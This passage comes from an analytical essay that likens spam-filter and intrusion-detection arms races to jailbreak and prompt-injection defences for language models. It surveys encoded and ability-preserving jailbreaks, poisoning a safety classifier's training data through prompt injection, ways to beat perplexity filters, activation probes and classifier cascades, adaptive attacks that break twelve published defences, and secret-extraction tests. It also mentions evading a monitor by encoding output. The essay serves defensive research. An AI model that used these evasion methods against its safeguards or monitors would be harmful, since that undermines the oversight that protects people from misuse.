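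Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the text, and much of the improvement came from better decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. This may also explain the conflict with the Llama results. The most damaging attacks in those results used a second language model to reword the prompt, and Zhu and colleagues did not test such attacks. Better decoding would not necessarily help a model if the rewording had altered the question or surrounded it with distracting material.

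These results show the same difference between padding and misspelling that appeared in spam. Adversarial suffixes, which leave the question intact, barely degrade any model's answers. Elaborate codes greatly degrade the answers of weaker models, and some still cause problems for the strongest. Unlike people reading spam, who did not become much better at deciphering garbled advertisements, each new generation of models has become better at reading disguised requests.

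Anthropic's researchers tested only Anthropic's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past the company's classifiers. They asked each question in ten ways, as a determined attacker might, and reported the best result. Five of the ten put the answer options in a second message in plain English, which would be risky for someone trying to avoid a classifier. Real attackers could therefore see larger losses than those measured.

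Jailbreaks reduced scores much more in a preliminary test of longer tasks, in which the model had to use tools and delegate work to copies of itself. On average, nine jailbreaks reduced the score by 40% for a variant of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse requests, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question sets. To hide such work from a monitor, the model would have to write only in encoded text. It did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the encoding, so a monitor would probably have caught it. However, a skilled attacker might find a way to adapt these jailbreaks that reduces performance less.

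### Disguise cost as a defence

For Graham's spammer, a weaker pitch meant fewer sales per million messages. A jailbreaker may need only one good answer, and can ask again in another form if the first is poor. Retrying helps most when the attacker can recognise a good answer. An expert may spot a wrong step that a novice would follow, so the loss of answer quality probably protects more against novices than against experts.

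The drop in accuracy after a jailbreak also gives more protection when a task has many steps. Suppose a plan needs ten correct answers, the model's errors are independent, and nobody checks them. At the 92.4% accuracy of Opus 4.6 on hard science questions, the plan succeeds 45% of the time. At the jailbroken average of 87.3%, it succeeds 26% of the time. A five-point drop in accuracy thus nearly halves the chance of success, though an attacker who can test each step would lose much less.

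A developer cannot tell from a percentage loss whether the remaining ability is dangerous. With an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning still did better on all five question sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause harm, a disguise that removes a fixed share of a model's ability only delays the problem until a stronger model appears.

Like the spammer in the theory of filters, a jailbreaker needs only the least damaging disguise that works, and an average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to how much damage that one does. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology requests and Anthropic's classifiers. Some complicated codes got 52% to 92% of the exchanges past the classifiers but lowered the model's accuracy on the question sets by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches automatically for a prefix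 to put before the question, got 92% to 100% past them and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Prefixes that lowered the classifier's score more did no more damage to the answers.

Cunningham and colleagues had warned in January, four months earlier, about this kind of disguise, which reduces the model's ability less. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on a loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe to release, unless they have measured that loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task. Blocking the disguises that preserve most of the model's ability could still force attackers to use ones that reduce it more, but a single ability-preserving disguise that gets through is enough to remove that protection.

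## Experiments with redesigned detectors

When defenders can't rely on disguising an attack to stop it from working, they have to build a better detector. Designers of spam filters, intrusion detectors and chatbot safeguards have mostly tried the same few changes, such as retraining on recent attacks and recording information that the old detector ignored.

### Retraining on observed attacks

Lowd and Meek called frequent retraining the only remedy they knew of for good-word attacks. To test it, they split their 10,000 test messages in half, padded the spam in one half with good words, and added that half to the original 500,000 training messages. Because 5,000 new messages would have had little influence among so many, they tried including up to 100 copies of each and kept the number that worked best. They measured how much padded spam the retrained filters blocked in the other half.

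Before retraining, padding reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining, the filters blocked about as much padded spam as the original filters had blocked without padding, with differences ranging from 1.4% more to 0.15% less. The maximum entropy filter, which had let nearly all padded spam through, recovered as fully as naive Bayes. Both filters also became slightly better at blocking ordinary spam.

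However, the padding in both halves came from the same word lists. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, point out that retraining works only if later attacks reuse words the filter has already seen in spam. In one test, they added 10 good words to each message in half of the training spam. An ordinary logistic regression filter then caught 32% more spam when they attacked it with 500 good words per message. They drew a different ten words for each training message, so the training mail probably covered most of their list of 1,000. With 30 words per training message, good words in new spam began to make the filter more likely to block it. A spammer with a fresh list would have avoided both effects. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that a filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new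 words.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (*Rapid Response*, 2024) tested known attacks and new variants separately. They gave the defender as few as one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers retrained Llama Guard 2 on these imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts, then used it to screen the prompts sent to three models.

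After a single example of each method, the success rate of new prompts made with the same methods fell by 99.6%. For altered versions of the methods, such as those using a different code or added misspellings, it fell by 93.6%. These results depended on the imitations. When the researchers trained the guard only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% after training on the full set of imitations.

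How the defender uses the examples also matters. In a simpler method, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the observed jailbreaks, and the system blocked any prompt that matched one. This reduced known attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse than the retrained guard against altered attacks. A list of patterns has the same weakness as a list of overused good words, since attackers can avoid what is on it.

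Retraining barely increased refusals of harmless prompts, because the researchers reset the guard's threshold to hold those refusals steady. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this result partly reflects their choice of data, as the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same public collection. Because the guard is a language model, text in a prompt could also sway its verdict directly, a weakness that no word-weight filter has. One of the six methods worked only after the researchers exploited this weakness.

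In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) are far more pessimistic about retraining. They compare safety training to patching software one security hole at a time, which leaves similar holes open. They argue that a defender cannot stay ahead while a new attack takes much less effort than a new defence. As an example, they cite a short instruction to disregard earlier instructions, which worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months. Their main precedent is memory corruption, in which an attacker gets a program to overwrite data it should not touch. After decades of patches, the lasting solution was to use programming languages that rule out such errors. They want language models to be similarly safe by design, but they do not test such a model.

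The results from Peng and colleagues weaken this argument without refuting it. If retraining a guard on one example and some automatically written imitations can stop most variants of an attack, a patch can take little effort and cover more than the original attack. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, and no attacker could study the retrained guard and respond. They say that someone who knows the method might be able to design attacks around it. They also note that somebody first has to notice a successful jailbreak, so the method suits harms that require many exchanges better than harms that a single answer could cause.

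### Poisoning the training data

If a detector keeps learning from attacks, attackers can choose some of what it learns. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, exploited this in SpamBayes, one of the filters that Wittel and Wu had tried to evade. Their attacker wanted to ruin the filter so that the user would switch it off, rather than to get past it. The attacker sent messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labelled these messages as spam and trained the filter on them.

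SpamBayes starts by giving each word a score between 0 and 1:

word score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose a client's surname appears in 5 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, so its spam score is 0. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages containing the name, it appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.95. The filter then adjusts scores for words it has rarely seen. The score of a common word such as "regards" would hardly change. But most legitimate messages contain some rare words, and the attack makes many of these words look like signs of spam at once.

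An attacker who controlled 1% of 10,000 training messages could make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so an owner who checked message length would easily notice them.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a smaller attack intended to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message could change how the filter classified it 60% of the time.

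One defence trained small filters with and without each new message and rejected any message that lowered accuracy too much. It caught all the word-stuffed attack messages and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack aimed at a single future email, because that attack did not measurably lower accuracy on the mail already in the test set. Another defence reset the filter's thresholds after each round of training, which kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but made the filter mark almost all spam as "unsure".

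*Rapid Poison* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the rapid-response method, which Anthropic uses in its deployed safeguards. An attacker can use prompt injection to get poisoned examples into the classifier's training data. With 1% of the data poisoned, the classifier blocked up to 100% of harmless inputs that had a feature the attacker had chosen, such as a subject or keyword. In another version of the attack, it missed up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a hidden trigger. This attack can therefore cause misses as well as false positives, whereas the spam attackers could cause only false positives because the owner labelled all their messages as spam.

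These figures are the worst cases, and a developer can inspect training data before using it. But inspection takes time, and the main advantage of rapid response is its speed.

### Detecting the disguise

The simplest good-word attack adds a list of unrelated words to the end of an advertisement, and a filter could learn to recognise such lists. Lowd and Meek expected this defence to fail, because a spammer could find real paragraphs on the internet that were rich in good words. They also suggested, in 2005, that a spammer could use a language model to turn the list into sentences.

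Adversarial suffixes raised the same possibility, since they often look like gibberish. A natural way to detect them is to measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the usual definition:

perplexity = exp(−average over tokens of log P(token | all earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a request contains 80 such tokens, followed by a 20-token suffix in which each token has a probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 60, because the ordinary text dilutes the suffix. A filter that measures 20 tokens at a time would find a stretch with a perplexity of 5,000.

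Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both types of filter with small open models. They also changed the suffix search to favour fluent text. At the strongest preference for fluency that still produced working attacks, the suffixes almost always got past the filter that measured whole prompts, but only 20% got past the one that measured one stretch of text at a time.

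Fluency is harder to achieve in a jailbreak suffix than in a spam message padded with good words. A good word lowers the spam score by the same amount in a list or a sentence, so the spammer can rearrange the padding freely. A suffix depends on particular tokens in a particular order, so the search has to find a sequence that both reads naturally and suppresses refusal.

Attackers can avoid this difficulty by starting with readable text. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack made of unreadable tokens but poorly against one written in ordinary language. The attacks in that study were prompt injections, but the filter measures only how predictable the text is, so its limits should be similar for jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues list several ways of generating fluent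 jailbreaks that get past perplexity filters.

Perplexity filters cause false positives too, because computer code, web addresses and mathematics can be hard to predict. Jain and colleagues concluded that perplexity filtering alone is heavy-handed. It still has some value as an additional check, and it takes little extra computation because a model already computes the probabilities it needs. It blocks the easiest automated attacks, so an attacker has to search harder or use a different method. Lowd and Meek correctly predicted that attackers would turn to plausible text, but they did not foresee that this could make some attacks harder to build.

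### Scoring the parts separately

Instead of scoring each message as a whole, Jorgensen and colleagues divided it into parts and treated it as spam if any part was spam. This approach, called multiple-instance learning, came from research on drugs, where a molecule can take several shapes and is useful if any one of them binds to the target. Their filter estimates the probability that each part is legitimate and multiplies:

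P(message is legitimate) = product over parts of P(part is legitimate)

If the sales pitch has a 10% chance of being legitimate and the rest of the message has a 95% chance, the whole message has a 9.5% chance. Adding good words to the rest of the message can raise that part's chance to at most 100%, which would raise the whole message's chance to only 10%.

This works only if the filter can separate the added words from the original spam. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of dividing a message. The most successful method sorted the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups, wherever they appeared, and the simplest cut the message in half. They tested the filters on 36,674 emails in order of arrival, training on each batch and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam messages and set each filter so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.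 The table gives the share of all spam that each filter caught.

| Filter | No padding | 500 good words added |
|---|---|---|
| Words sorted into groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine, whole message | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes, whole message | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Half of the spam had no padding, so a filter could miss every padded message and still catch about 50%. By that measure, the attack almost completely succeeded against naive Bayes. The filter that sorted words into groups kept most of its accuracy without any training on padded mail, which Jorgensen and colleagues considered its main advantage over retraining. Mixing good words throughout a message could defeat the filter that split messages in half, lowering its detection rate from 67.3% to 50.6%.

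With separate scoring, the filter performed slightly worse when nobody was attacking (first column), because legitimate words also help it recognize genuine mail, such as the invented bank letter described earlier. When Jorgensen and colleagues discarded the neutral and legitimate groups, padding had no effect, but the filter caught at most 75.7% of spam.

The researchers also tested the filters against an unrealistically well-informed spammer, who knew their features and training data and added every useful good word to every spam message. Logistic regression caught 6% of the spam. The filter that sorted words still caught 74%, but only 77% of the messages it blocked were spam. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

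Language-model developers ran into the same dilution problem with activation probes. A simple probe scores each token from the model's activations and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains 50 harmful ones, and the probe gives each harmful token a score of 4 and every other token −2. The average is −1.97, almost the same as the −2 for a harmless prompt, but the highest score is still 4.

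Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. One of their redesigned probes uses several sets of weights. It takes the highest token score for each set and adds up these maximums, so a long harmless passage cannot dilute the signal. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced a probe that averages over short stretches of the prompt and uses the highest average, which reduces the risk that one odd token in a long, harmless prompt will set off an alarm. Kramár and colleagues combined the two ideas, using stretches of 10 tokens.

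The spam filter and the probes have the same difficulty in training, because people usually label a whole message or conversation without marking which part is harmful. If every token in a harmful conversation counts as harmful, the probe learns that its polite opening is dangerous too. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe already scored as most harmful:

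weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum over all tokens of exp(score)

Each score is an average over 16 tokens. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation gets almost no weight, so the probe can score it as harmless with little penalty. But a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it.

In one respect, probes protect less than the spam filter that sorted words. In that filter, adding good words to the legitimate group leaves the score of the spam-like group unchanged. With a probe, padding might change the score of the harmful part itself, because a token's activations depend on all the text before it. Encouragingly, Kim and colleagues could still detect the harm at the harmful question when it was part of a batch. But Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who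 adapt to the defence.

Dilution matters more now that models work for hours as agents. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested probes and other monitors on 6,282 records of agents' work. Half were longer than about 19,000 tokens, and the longest was over 220,000. It counted a record as harmful if any labelled part was harmful, the same rule Jorgensen and colleagues had used for email. It also counted alarms on harmless replies within harmful records as false positives, so a monitor had to locate the harmful replies as well as flag the record.

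*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested a monitor on attacks spread over several sessions, much like the split requests that Glukhov and colleagues had described. The monitor could process a million tokens, and no log exceeded 133,000, but it still missed some attacks among the harmless activity. Detection improved when an earlier stage selected a small part of the log for the monitor to process.

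### Giving the detector more information

Wagner and Soto had recommended that intrusion detectors monitor the arguments of system calls, such as the name of the file a program wants to open. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues built a detector that does this in *Anomalous System Call Detection* (2006). It learns what normal arguments look like for each type of call a program makes, then compares new arguments with them on properties such as length, mix of characters and structure.

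For length, the detector calculates the mean and variance in normal use. For an argument longer than the mean, it uses an upper limit on how often such a deviation should occur:

p = variance / (length − mean)²

If file names average 30 characters with a variance of 100, a name of 330 characters gets a value of 100/300², or about 0.001. Names shorter than average raise no suspicion. Padding an argument can only make it more suspicious, so an intruder, unlike a spammer, gains nothing from it.

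On a standard set of recorded activity from 1999, the detector found all 25 attacks that exploited one type of programming error, with 39 false alarms in about 128,000 system calls. Forrest's sequence-checking method missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms. Part of the improvement came from how Mutz and colleagues combined the checks. Simply adding the scores caused about twice as many false alarms as their method, which took into account when each check was reliable. For example, checking the mix of characters in a file name is unreliable when the name is very short.

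Inoue and Somayaji worried that a detector that observes more would raise more false alarms. This detector raised fewer, but it recorded other information instead of the order of calls. Its false alarms came from legitimate behaviour missing from the training data, such as a login by a new user.

Mutz and colleagues also ran the published exploit that Wagner and Soto had disguised. Their detector flagged 86 system calls, most of them because they contained binary data where the program normally used readable text. Mutz and colleagues did not run the disguised version, but they inferred that inserting harmless calls would not have hidden the attack, because their detector judges each call by itself. They acknowledge that an intruder could still imitate normal arguments. If a system also checked sequences, the intruder would have to imitate normal arguments and normal sequences at once.

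Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers also made an attacker get past two detectors, one for the prompt and one for the answer. Both were trained on examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The models then translated and reworded the examples and added known jailbreaks. The developer can therefore train against a new kind of request by changing a rule, without waiting for real attacks. Sharma and colleagues also trained the prompt detector to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since the answer detector might not recognise an answer written in that code.

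To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got more than six answered in detail comparable to an unguarded model's, or all ten answered with even half that detail. One apparent success depended on a bug that let some text through after the classifier had raised an alarm.

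The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, increased refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks, so the 3,000 hours of human effort are not evidence of how well it resists attacks.

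In further testing, attackers got past this pair of classifiers by scattering a request through harmless text and having the model disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the whole exchange as the model writes its answer. A scattered request often becomes recognisable when the model starts to put the pieces together.

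The exchange classifier combines data that Anthropic's two classifiers already had between them, whereas Mutz and colleagues recorded data that the older detectors had never used. It needed no special training, because the researchers applied the existing input classifier to whole exchanges. This used about 50% more computing power than the old pair, because the input classifier, the larger of the two, now processed the answers too.

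### Cascades and probes

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues arranged classifiers in a cascade. A classifier that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better classifier that needs more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because they lead only to a second check rather than a refusal. In their first cascade, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

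The final version replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run. About 5.5% of traffic went on to the second stage, where the system combined both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination of the probe and the separate classifier worked better than either alone on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The two tended to make more different mistakes than a pair of separate classifiers did, which supports Inoue and Somayaji's preference for combining different detectors. But the recorded attempts predate the probe, so nobody had designed them to fool it. An attacker who can keep the probe's score low never reaches the second stage.

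In Google's cascade, the probe decides when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between. Kramár and colleagues found that the cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

Anthropic again paid people to try to make each system answer forbidden questions, this time eight of them. In the next table, a jailbreak counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

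| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

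The clearest result is the reduction in computation. The evidence for differences in robustness is weaker because testers found very few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as weak as the old pair, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three systems that read whole exchanges had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. That is better evidence for exchange classifiers in general than for any ranking among the three. The comparisons are also limited because the researchers changed the questions and payments between some tests, and the classifiers did not all guard the same model.

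The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month, which Anthropic describes as a large improvement on the earlier 0.38%. Most of this difference does not come from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old pair of classifiers for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The exchange classifier and first cascade refused even less than the final system.

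People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak that got all eight questions answered with half the detail of an unguarded model. Four jailbreaks had achieved this against the old pair, after an average of 27 hours' work each, and one had achieved it against the exchange classifier after 100 hours.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade either. Experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools, but the vulnerability rates in the table do not include their discoveries. A rate per thousand attempts mostly reflects how often the programme's participants succeed, whereas a developer worried about the most capable attackers needs to know how long those attackers take to succeed once.

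## Tests by attackers who know the defence

In 2002, Wagner and Soto recommended that every paper proposing a new intrusion detector include a detailed analysis of how an intruder might evade it. Designers at the time usually judged a detector by how many currently popular attacks it caught, which measured its performance only against intruders who did not know about it.

Wagner and Soto compared intrusion detection with cryptography, where it is widely accepted that people must learn to break codes before they can make good ones, and where many ciphers are trusted because they have survived concerted attacks by experts. Intrusion detection had no such tradition. Wagner and Soto also asked designers to release complete implementations so that outsiders could test them.

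The published exploit in Wagner and Soto's experiment tried by default to escape from a "chroot jail", a common defence that confines a program to one part of the file system. They concluded that once a weak protection becomes widespread enough, attackers routinely build a way around it into all their attacks. A detector could therefore do well in tests, become popular for that reason, and then stop working.

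### What a list of old attacks measures

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes method to suit it. Testing a defence with such an attacker measures something different from testing it on a list of old attacks:

result on a fixed list = share of the listed attacks that succeed

worst case = success rate of the best attack that the attacker can find and afford

The attacks on the list worked against some earlier system. Designers often train a defence on similar attacks, or adjust it until it blocks them, so a success rate near zero may only mean that the defence has learned those examples. Suppose the owner of the mortgage filter collects 1,000 advertisements padded with "minutes" and "regards", and retrains the filter until it blocks them all, so that the attack success rate on that list is zero. If "agenda" and "sincerely" have large enough negative weights, a spammer can switch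 to those words and get through every time.

A fixed test set works well in most of machine learning because future inputs tend to resemble past ones, but an attacker has a reason to choose inputs that don't.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that most new defences for language models faced either a fixed set of old prompts or a general-purpose automated attack that nobody had adapted to the defence. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, considered this worse than the practice in image-classifier research a decade earlier.

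"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences against four kinds of attack. The first used gradients, which show how small changes to a prompt would affect the model's output. In the second, a language model learned by reinforcement to write more successful prompts. The third repeatedly altered the prompts that had worked best so far. The fourth was an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences. Each defence was tested with the methods that seemed most likely to succeed against it. The table gives the best automated results.

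| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in a prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
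| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

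The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly kept each defence's original test and the tests differ.

The result for MELON is a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps a defence. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing what the second request will be. An automated attack with no knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of the paper and code succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy helped only a little.

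The classifiers failed because many of the successful inputs looked like ordinary office instructions, a problem familiar from the theory of mimicry. A classifier could not have blocked these inputs without also blocking many harmless ones. The automated attack had an advantage over Lowd and Meek's spammer and most chatbot users because it received the classifier's confidence score as well as its verdict.

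Training on examples of attacks had failed in the same way for image classifiers. The only method that made them meaningfully robust was to generate new attacks against the model throughout training, and this protected only against the kinds of attack used. This is a reason for caution about the retraining results of Peng and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, who did not test against attackers who adapted to the defence.

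On a selected group of defences and tasks, the human contestants found a way through every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. The result compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program. With image classifiers, simple algorithms had been much better than people at finding attacks, which gave researchers a fairly standard test that took little effort to run. Nasr and colleagues think attacking language models is more like the rest of computer security, where experts write attacks for a particular target.

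They therefore recommend that designers try to break their own defences by hand, and release code that makes it easy for others to try. Wagner and Soto had recommended much the same 23 years earlier.

### What the study leaves out

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power. They wanted to know whether the attacker could break each defence at all, and did not measure how much work it took. They defend this as standard practice in security, where designers assume a well-equipped opponent who knows the system. A cipher can be secure because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours has no comparable protection.

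That is a fair standard for the word "secure", but the effort an attack takes also matters to a developer. A success rate above 90% could describe a defence that fails within an hour or one that fails after a month of expert work. Lowd and Meek's spammer would give up if the test messages cost more than the extra deliveries were worth, and a novice looking for dangerous instructions may give up much sooner. Nasr and colleagues agree that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and suggest studying how few resources attacks as strong as theirs would need.

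The study also tested fewer jailbreak defences than its subtitle might suggest. It tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and the other defences against prompt injection. Three of the four separate classifiers were small models, and none was the kind of system that Anthropic uses to guard its own models. The findings are strong evidence against trusting a low success rate on old attacks, but they do not establish how long a well-funded production system would withstand attack.

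### Defences that held longer

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* is more optimistic about training on attacks. Google continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and used the results to train Gemini 2.5. Google found that this kind of training can make a model harder to manipulate without noticeably harming its other abilities, contrary to a common belief among researchers.

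Google does not think this training is enough by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack. It recommends defences at every level, from the model to the application and the servers, and expects most of them to make attacks harder but not impossible. It also found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on fixed tests. Half of the report's 14 authors, including Nasr, also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the report's agreement with that paper isn't independent confirmation.

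Only part of Google's experience with prompt injection applies to jailbreaks. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself, such as a request to forward an email, so the model has to learn that it came from someone with no right to give it. A jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, so learning to ignore third parties' instructions would not help. The case for testing with adaptive attacks applies to both.

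Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared how long different defences lasted. They put three secrets, such as an access code, into the hidden instructions of a Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot with its safety filters switched off. A second copy of the model tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and using the replies to improve its next attempts. The table shows when each defence had a nearly complete leak, meaning a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

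| Defence | Round of the nearly complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's message | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Marks around the user's message | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of the above combined | None in 500 |

A tester who ran a short test and saw only near-zero scores could not have told whether the defence was sound or about to fail. In every defence that eventually failed, scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. After 25 rounds, the defence with rules at both the start and the end had leaked in only 0.4% of attempts, with a worst score of 0.05.

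The output filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report that nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when the filter was used, alone or with the other defences, though they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. They say the filter works because no prompt can change its rules and it only has to look for a short list of known strings.

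However, Deep and colleagues counted leaks much as the filter detects them, by searching each reply for exact matches to the secrets or phrases from the instructions. A reply that spelled out a secret letter by letter, or put it into code, could have passed the filter and been counted as safe. The result therefore shows only that the filter stops exact copies. They acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss reworded and encoded leaks. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that offers this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

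The defences that relied on the model also worked better together than their individual results suggest. With everything except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.1. Each secret counted for 0.3, so none of those replies contained a complete one. Together, these weak defences kept all three secrets from appearing in plain text for 500 rounds, longer than any of them did alone.

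For jailbreaks, the obvious counterpart of the output filter is a safety classifier that checks the model's answer. Like the filter, it is outside the model, so a prompt that gets the model to produce a harmful answer must also get that answer past the classifier. But harmful answers are hard even to define, so a developer cannot list them all as strings. The classifier has to learn what counts as harmful from examples, and an attacker can look for cases it gets wrong.

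Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, because a model cannot reveal a password it never received. This advice may carry over better. Similarly, a developer could try to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning some harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precisely it works in practice.

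### How long an expert needs

The Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also measures the effort an attack takes, which Nasr and colleagues left out. Its experts act as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if the resulting answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

By December 2025, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though some took much longer to find than others. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the earlier model in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The later model required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The Institute expected a novice to need far longer.

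Two models are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute found much less progress on other subjects and on models with public weights, since anyone can remove their safeguards. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent commercial models. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences.

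More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public contest, a model's score on hard science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Google also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to manipulate.

The differences between companies persisted into 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking under the same conditions. An attacker who needs only one capable model can choose the least protected, so a strong defence at one company may mainly send attackers to another.

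Developers now run large adaptive tests of their own. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using computing time equal to more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a common AI processor. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, applies a fix and tests again.

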